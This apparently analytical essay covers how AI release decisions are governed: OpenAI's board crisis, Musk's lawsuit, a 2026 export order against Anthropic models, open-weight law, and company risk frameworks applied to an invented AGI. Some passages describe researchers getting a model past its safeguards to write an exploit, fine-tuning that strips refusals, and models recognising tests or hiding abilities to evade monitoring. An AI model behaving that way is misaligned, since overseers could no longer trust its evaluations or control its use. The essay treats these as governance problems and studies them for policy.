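| Power over a particular release | Its committee can halt one | None in the published design |
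| Who can reduce its powers | The Foundation's own board, after giving the attorney general notice | A large enough majority of shareholders, even without the trustees' consent |

Anthropic's trustees have less reason to care about the share price, but to stop a release they would have to persuade the directors or replace them. The OpenAI Foundation can act directly, but its grants depend on OpenAI's value. By September 2026 its stake was worth close to $200 billion, so a shutdown that halved the company's value would cost the Foundation nearly $100 billion it could have spent on curing diseases. A rule that directors consider only the mission is therefore weaker than it seems, because a director could sincerely conclude that the mission required OpenAI to keep selling its AGI.

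### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the non-profit's six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nobody seriously disputed their right to do so. But Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Chan Loui observes that the staff all had a financial interest in the for-profit company and that few people were standing up for the non-profit. Altman was back within five days, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted against him, lost their seats.

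During the crisis, OpenAI's executives told the directors that their decision could destroy the company. According to The New York Times, Toner replied that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. The remark is second-hand, and Toner later said the board had dismissed Altman to strengthen OpenAI. But it is hard to fault as a reading of OpenAI's documents, because the mission is about humanity and doesn't require OpenAI to survive. The company also promised in its Charter to help a rival in some circumstances.

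The remark was much less useful for predicting what would happen next. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued the same work at a company with no duty to put humanity first. Destroying OpenAI might then have been consistent with the mission without advancing it. A board that votes to shut down an AGI has the same problem if the people who built it can start again elsewhere.

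In *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, law professors Murray and Andhov (2026) conclude that commercial interests prevailed over the mechanism meant to keep OpenAI accountable. That is broadly right, but the board also weakened its own position by explaining so little. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and directors who wouldn't say exactly what he had done. A board that shut down an AGI for deceiving its testers could show employees the test results, and some employees might already share the board's fears.

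Before voting, such a board would need a public explanation, support from senior researchers, and control over the weights that no executive could override. It would also need to know what its main cloud supplier would do, since that company may have the computers on which the staff could start again. Kolter's delays met no resistance, probably because a delay postpones revenue and leaves everybody's shares intact. This is a reason to start with a pause, which gives a board time to win support for a shutdown.

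### What the courts left undecided

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's founding promises in court. In his first lawsuit, filed in a California state court in February 2024, he claimed that the founders had agreed to build AGI as a non-profit and to make the technology open. He also claimed that GPT-4 was already AGI, and asked the court to declare that Microsoft's licence therefore didn't cover it. He dropped the case that June and brought a new one in federal court in August.

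Musk would have had difficulty proving that OpenAI promised openness. The certificate's wording supported him, but it contained the qualification "when applicable", and he had replied "Yup" when Sutskever wrote in 2016 that OpenAI should become less open. The claim about GPT-4 would have required a judge to choose a definition of AGI, and experts had not agreed on one.

By the 2026 trial, the case was mainly about money and OpenAI's structure. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. He wanted $150 billion for charity and an end to the for-profit structure, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a nine-member jury found that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The jury was only advisory, but the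 judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

The verdict therefore doesn't establish whether OpenAI kept its promises. Murray and Andhov think the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a non-profit's duties. State attorneys general are better placed, since supervising charities is their job and, unlike Musk, they don't run a competing AI company. The California memorandum gives the attorney general regular meetings with OpenAI and 21 days' notice before the Foundation approves certain changes, such as a change of control, but no vote on releasing a model.

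Delay is a bigger obstacle than who brings the case. More than two years passed between Musk's first complaint and the verdict, and by then people could download models far stronger than GPT-4. A judge can issue an emergency order within days, but only if somebody with the right to sue knows about the planned release. If a board publishes an AGI's weights without notice, a court can punish the company afterwards but can't undo the release.

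### The export-control order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version, to selected security partners. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code that exploited one. The government learned of their report. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, a former White House adviser, who says that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it refused.

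On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases.

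The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos again. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

In exchange, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. It had also trained a new filter, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupted harmless programming work more often.

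The order probably did not prevent much harm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, Fable's behaviour added almost no risk. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government has not published any evidence to the contrary. Officials may have worried less about this exploit than about what the next bypass would unlock, since Anthropic itself had advertised the underlying model's hacking ability. The security researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), argued that a company that keeps calling its product a munition should expect a government to believe it.

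### Whether the order was lawful

Export law lets the Commerce Department use a private letter to require a single company to get a licence for something it could previously do freely. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions cited in the letter to Anthropic. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other requires a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

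Critics doubt that either provision extends that far. The second concerns particular countries, but the order covered citizens of every foreign country, including Britain and Canada. A more basic objection is that people who use Fable over the internet receive only its answers, while the model's weights stay on a server. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce itself treated remote use of software as not being an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which it would have had little reason to do if they already covered it.

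The government's best reply is based on distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. If foreign laboratories can copy much of Fable's ability this way, giving them access comes close to giving them the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because under export rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as releasing its source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the code from the program. Rozenshtein mentions that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. That could justify blocking those answers, but would justify blocking all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters didn't work.

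A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The Commerce Department lifted the order a week later, which left much less for a court to decide, so it remains unclear whether the government has the power to issue a similar order again.

Some critics also suspected a grudge. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier that year, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* warns that without broader safety rules, officials may have only private orders like this one, which leave the public unable to judge the threat. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. That seems right, because an official who can switch off a dangerous model by letter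 could also do so to a political opponent's model.

### Why published weights are out of reach

Anthropic could obey the order within hours because it and its cloud partners controlled the machines that ran the models. If it had published the weights on 9 June, the order three days later would have stopped only its own service, and other companies could have kept hosting the model, as they do with Kimi K3.

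The government could still have ordered American download sites and cloud companies to remove the model, but it could not have ordered the owners of servers abroad to do so. A foreign intelligence service would have been among the first to make a copy.

Export law would also have been harder to apply if the weights had been public. Export rules exempt software that is already widely available to the public. Anthropic could try to rely on this exemption for a hosted model, but it fits freely downloadable weights much better. Rozenshtein considers a model's weights the clearest example of a technology that export law can control. The government's legal position is therefore strongest while the weights are secret and may largely disappear once the developer publishes them.

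If a board keeps an AGI closed so that it can withdraw the system later, government officials can also withdraw the system or demand it for themselves. A board that distrusts the government might publish early to prevent this. The threat of seizure could therefore push a developer into publishing, which nobody can reverse, so governments have good reason to set out their powers and limits in advance.

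### The law on open release

No major jurisdiction forbids a company from publishing the weights of an AGI, but the European Union comes closest to regulating the decision. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document how the models work. The Act exempts models under free and open-source licences from most of this paperwork, as long as the developer publishes the weights and basic information about the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

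The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates that number by multiplying the weights used for each token by the number of training tokens, then by six. A model that used 100 billion weights for each of 20 trillion tokens would come to 1.2 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. An AGI would almost certainly exceed it. Its developer would have to test the model, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents, whether or not it published the weights.

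The Act leaves the first decision with the developer, but a developer that ignored these duties would face fines. The European Commission can also order a company to withdraw or recall a model. That power is as limited as the American one once the weights are published, so European regulators would have to act before the release, based on the developer's tests.

American federal policy has been friendlier to open models and less predictable. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer" and promised to support open models, partly because they could become global standards. An executive order of 2 June 2026 kept cooperation on new models voluntary. Ten days later the government cut off Fable, a closed model, while anyone could still download Kimi K2.7.

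Members of Congress are pursuing several approaches. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a Senate bill that would require developers of advanced systems to submit to a federal evaluation programme before deployment, which the bill expressly defines to include open-source release. Developers who ignored the requirement would pay at least $1 million a day. This bill would come closest to establishing a government check before release, while a check can still work.

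The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Whether the ban would cover a board's AGI depends on how the banned systems are defined. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. But the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to do so.

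As the summary words it, the bill would also ban AGI. The board would have nothing left to decide, because the agency would supervise the system's destruction. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that models already in use have the traits the bill would prohibit. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that on the day Sanders announced the bill, Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, said the company's new Astra model might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, which made that objection more plausible. The bill has little chance in a Republican Congress.

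### Chinese models and China's position

American law has less reach over Chinese open-weight models than over any others. On 20 November 2026, two Republican-led House committees, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, reported on their seven-month investigation of American companies that use these models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The companies chose the models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. The committees compare the models to the Huawei network equipment that Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. They expect models to be harder to trace than the equipment, since a company can download one, alter it, rename it and build it into another product.

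The committees also describe a series of break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The break-ins are better evidence of harm from open models than a count of newly disclosed vulnerabilities, though they don't show what the attacker could have done with other tools.

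Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees warn that removing the models later would take years. The committees want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build American open models that can compete. These measures would limit who relies on Chinese models, but they wouldn't stop a criminal from using one. Z.AI is already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it. The listing did not prevent Z.AI from publishing GLM-5.3 or Americans from downloading the model.

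The second recommendation creates a problem for anyone who wants American laboratories to keep their strongest systems closed. If companies use Chinese models because no American model matches them on price and performance, the obvious remedy is to release the weights of better American models. Releasing models several months behind the best might be enough, since most businesses don't need an AGI for tasks such as answering customers' questions.

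China's government promotes open models as national policy. The State Council, its cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and the House committees quote researchers at a state academy who describe cheap exports as a way to make other countries dependent. An advisory body to Congress, cited by The News, says openness helps Chinese developers stay near the frontier despite their shortage of advanced chips. The government may have both aims, and Chinese companies have their own reasons to give models away, such as winning customers who distrust a closed Chinese service.

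This support has limits. China's rules for generative AI, in force since 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they restrict what a chatbot may tell Chinese users more than what a company may publish for foreigners. But a national safety framework issued in September 2025 warned that criminals could retrain open models for harmful purposes. The House committees also say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If an AGI seemed likely to give China a military or economic lead, its government would have the same reason as Washington to keep the weights in the country.

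## Rules that make openness depend on tested risk

Current laws mostly leave developers to judge whether a model is safe enough to publish. Many large developers do so under their own safety frameworks, which Zhang describes as nested if-then commitments. A board with such rules has to decide what must be true before it opens an AGI system and who will check, but it doesn't have to decide once and for all whether AGI should be open.

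### Closed at first

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early version of this idea. It recommended that developers and governments accept that some models will be "too risky to open-source, at least initially". Such a model might become safe to publish once society had better defences and developers had better safeguards. Until then, a developer that finds significant threats that outweigh the benefits should, by default, share the model in ways other than open-sourcing it.

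Seger and colleagues ask developers to start by stating why they want to open a model, because another arrangement may serve the same purpose at less risk. For example, if a system that designs drugs might also design poisons, a designated operator could run it under tight control and make the medicines available to everyone. They say a developer that still wants to publish its model should assess the risks more thoroughly than it would for a hosted service, and let outside testers fine-tune the model as an attacker would. They also want governments to enforce these precautions through licensing, liability or fines when the stakes are high.

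They set no threshold, however. A board could agree with every recommendation and still not know whether its own system was too risky.

### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI

The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues goes further towards a procedure. It assesses an open-weight release on four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model and under what oversight. With open weights, this could be a hospital, a bank or a private computer in any country.
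- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm. Human attackers range from ordinary users who copy published jailbreaks, through skilled developers and professional teams, to groups with resources comparable to the developer's own.
- **Enabling capability:** the abilities that make a particular harm possible, especially any whose absence would prevent it.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

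A release crosses the threshold when the environment, the threats and the model's abilities together create more risk than society can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish one year and acceptable a few years later.

Tse and colleagues set the threshold lower for open weights than for a hosted model. The developer of a hosted model can assess it with its refusals and monitoring in place, and can turn users away. Published weights are available to every kind of attacker, so the developer has to assess the most that a well-resourced group could get out of them by fine-tuning.

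The assessment puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for "uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned variants". In the yellow zone, the developer may stage the release, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, or limit access to vetted users or a hosted service. In the red zone, the developer suspends or postpones the release and assesses the model again. If a model turns out to be red after publication, the developer can only help others limit the damage.

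How much scrutiny a model needs depends on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. One that equals them needs standardised tests and shared safety guidance, and one well below them needs only simplified tests and self-governance by the community. This spares small developers a lot of work. But a dangerous model that leads in January may only match its rivals by July, and it would then need less scrutiny even though it could do the same harm. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to periodically review whether cumulative growth in abilities should change the threshold.

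The framework contains no numerical thresholds and calls for a "holistic judgment" instead of a separate test for each dimension, so two honest assessors could put the same model in different zones. Its red lines come from a companion document by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab. They also cover loss of control, which the framework otherwise leaves out. A developer might therefore have to suspend a release over a risk that the framework doesn't explain how to assess for open weights.

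### Meta's and OpenAI's thresholds

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, is more specific and covers open, controlled-access and closed models. A model is "High" risk if deploying it "could substantially contribute to any threat scenario associated with a catastrophic outcome". Meta may deploy such a model only with tested mitigations that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". A model is "Critical" if merely continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to such a scenario, or if deploying it "could uniquely enable" one and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the proposed form of release.

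For hacking, a model stays at "moderate or lower" if it scores below 75% in every category of simple exercises. It gets ten tries at each exercise and needs to succeed only once. A model with a 13% chance of success on each try would reach 75%, so the threshold flags even models that fail most of their tries. Models that reach it in any category face harder tests. A model counts as High if it breaks into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without alerting standard defences.

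For biology, Meta gives an example of the refusals it would require before deploying a model whose risk is above "moderate or lower". The model must respond safely to at least 80% of the requests in the BioTIER test, and to at least 40% when testers use typical techniques for getting past refusals. The second figure is lenient, because if each try is independent, someone who asks three times would get at least one unsafe answer about 94% of the time. Meta may raise the figure where the risk is greater, and for an open release it also considers attackers who can fine-tune the model.

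OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds in each of three fields. (A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.)

| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or can do all the engineering or synthesis itself with connected equipment |
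| Cybersecurity | "Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Builds working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a goal |
| Self-improvement | Is worth "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" to every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

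A model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. If a decision to publish an existing model's weights makes the earlier reports out of date, the model needs a new review, and the tests should then include fine-tuning.

Both companies use a baseline that doesn't move when rivals advance, so a dangerous model doesn't start to look harmless just because others have caught up. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021, and Meta compares cyberattacks with what would be feasible without frontier AI. However, if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, as long as this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also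 announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

Executives make the initial decision at both companies. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level, and either may approve deployment after reviewing the remaining risk. The Chief AI Officer oversees the whole process, and the board provides general oversight of compliance. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a delegate decides and can do so without the group. The board can reverse the decision.

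### An invented AGI

Suppose a company's board deems its system AGI on 1 December, and some directors want to publish the weights. The system is six months ahead of every rival, open or closed. In trials with harmless substitutes, it guides novices through most of the work of making a known pathogen. It also breaks into a simulated corporate network without setting off an alarm. As a hosted service, it responds safely to 98% of dangerous biology requests, and to 70% when testers try to get past its refusals. After fine-tuning that costs a few hundred dollars, it responds safely to 3%.

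| Rules | What the board should do today | What would change the answer | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seger and colleagues | Keep the weights private and consider staged or vetted access | Better defences or safeguards, or benefits that outweigh the risk | The developer and outside assessors, with government oversight |
| Tse and colleagues | Limit access if the system is yellow, suspend release if it is red | Durable safeguards or a more resilient society | The developer, with an outside audit |
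| Meta | Offer a hosted service if its mitigations hold, but keep the weights private | Mitigations that survive fine-tuning | Two executives |
| OpenAI | Offer a protected service if the system is High, halt development if it is Critical | Safeguards that meet the required standard | The chief executive, whom the board can overrule |

None of these rules would let the board publish the weights today, mainly because of the fine-tuning result. The system does not qualify for Tse and colleagues' green zone because the altered copy is dangerous. Whether it falls in the yellow or red zone depends on the borrowed red lines.

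Under Meta's rules, the hosted service passes the example test for biology, but it would also need effective protection against hacking. A proposal to publish the weights could move the same system from High to Critical, because with a six-month lead it might be the only system that makes some attack possible, and Meta could not mitigate that risk after publication. The board could avoid the Critical rating by dropping the proposal.

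OpenAI's rules would rate the system High in both biology and cybersecurity, but it could rate higher in self-improvement. A system that matches people at most intellectual work could probably do a research engineer's job, and it might be able to automate AI research completely. Complete automation would make it Critical, and OpenAI would have to halt development even if it never intended to release the system.

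Now suppose a rival publishes the weights of an equal system in June. Under Tse and colleagues' framework, the board's system would need less scrutiny and its marginal risk would fall. OpenAI's exception might let the board loosen the filters on its hosted service, but it would hardly justify publishing the weights as well, because that release would be no more protective than the rival's. Under Meta's rules, the system would no longer "uniquely enable" an attack, but it could still "substantially contribute" to one and so remain High.

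If an AGI were excellent at office work but poor at biology and hacking, the misuse thresholds would not prevent its publication. Meta's tests for loss of control would still apply, and they become more demanding once a model can reliably do software tasks that take a professional two hours.

### Developers that grade themselves

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the company's Critical threshold for hacking. It paused the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet new security requirements, but let other work continue.

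OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August. By then it had also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of the break-in at Hugging Face, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. The new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and described stronger safeguards for release.

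The rule therefore had real and expensive effects. But OpenAI already had a Critical model while it was working out what such a model required. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before reaching that level, and on 18 August it was still promising a revision. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had criticised the company for not having worked out its response to Critical abilities, and for not specifying in the framework how much assurance the safeguards must provide. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for this work in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

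Meta has also changed its rules, which now cover more models but leave the company more freedom in how it handles them. In the 2025 version, the response to a High model was "Do not release" and the response to a Critical one was "Stop". These are now "Deploy with mitigations" and "Develop with Mitigations". A model can also now count as High without being essential to an attack.

Outside assessors would help, but Seger and colleagues warn that developers may choose "friendly" ones who share their concerns or depend on them for money. Someone other than the developer should therefore choose the assessor, and the developer should publish its thresholds before testing begins. New requirements in California and the European Union help a little, and in May OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices align with them. But governments have so far mostly required transparency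 about misuse risks, according to Zhang, so companies still choose most of the thresholds.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Even an honest assessor may misjudge a model, because testers may not find the best way to bring out an ability and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what users may later achieve. If a model appears to be hiding its abilities, the company plans to find a way round this or use a cautious upper estimate. Meta keeps some of its tests from the staff who train its models, and treats a model as able to evade monitoring unless it can rule this out with reasonable confidence.

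Counting doubt as danger is sensible, but as models improve, a strict rule would block more harmless models along with the dangerous ones. Zhang quotes a warning from Anthropic that clearly ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". The developer of a hosted service can still start with a few users and correct its mistakes, so doubt should count more against publishing the weights than against hosting the model. If the invented AGI recognised most of its tests, the board should not rely on the 98% figure even for the hosted service, and certainly not for a release it couldn't reverse.

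### Commercial reasons in safety language

A company that sells access to its models profits if its tests show that open weights are too dangerous, while one that wants people to adopt its open models profits from the opposite result. Z.AI, which publishes its weights, helped write a framework that applies light scrutiny to models well below the closed frontier. Commercial considerations also appear in the rules. Meta promises tighter control over the weights of a Critical model insofar as this is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". It attaches no such condition to High models, which are less dangerous.

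A conditional rule can make these interests easier to see, though it doesn't remove them. Each developer should name the test results that would make it switch from closed to open releases, or the reverse. Outsiders can then check whether the company follows the rule when doing so costs money. If a developer keeps an old model closed long after free models have overtaken it in every dangerous field, safety is probably not the main reason.

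### Whether an AGI could ever pass

The most serious objection from supporters of openness is that an AGI might never qualify for release. If it remains dangerous without its safeguards, and fine-tuning always removes them, no amount of testing will make the weights safe to publish, and a rule that sounds temporary would keep the system closed permanently.

Improvements in societal resilience can justify reconsidering a decision, because defences can improve while the weights stay the same. The board in the example could publish its conditions for doing so. In software, it might require that the maintainers of essential programs have used the system to check their code, and that hospitals and power companies install urgent fixes within a week. In biology, it might require that companies that make DNA to order screen every sequence, a measure Tse and colleagues mention, and that early detection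 of outbreaks is working. Outside testers would then attack these defences with a fine-tuned copy of the system, and the board would review the results every six months.

The software conditions might be met within a few years, but the biological ones could take much longer. Delay would also help if the company and its rivals had built stronger systems by then, because defenders could use those against attackers who had only the old one. An AGI is therefore much more likely to qualify for open release once newer systems have overtaken it. Researchers and small companies would still gain a great deal from it, but it would do little to limit the power of whoever owned the newest system. People who want openness for that purpose would also need shared access or a say in how the company is run.

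Some systems may never meet the conditions. If anyone with a copy could start a pandemic and no defence was good enough, the system should stay closed permanently, and the board should admit that the closure is permanent. The company's executives would then have lasting control over a system that nobody else could have, which is a reason to let someone else decide who may use it. Seger and colleagues describe a trust that holds a "golden share", which can outvote all the others, and is governed by a committee either elected or drawn by lot from the public. The committee would need expert advice, but its members would have no commercial stake in the system.
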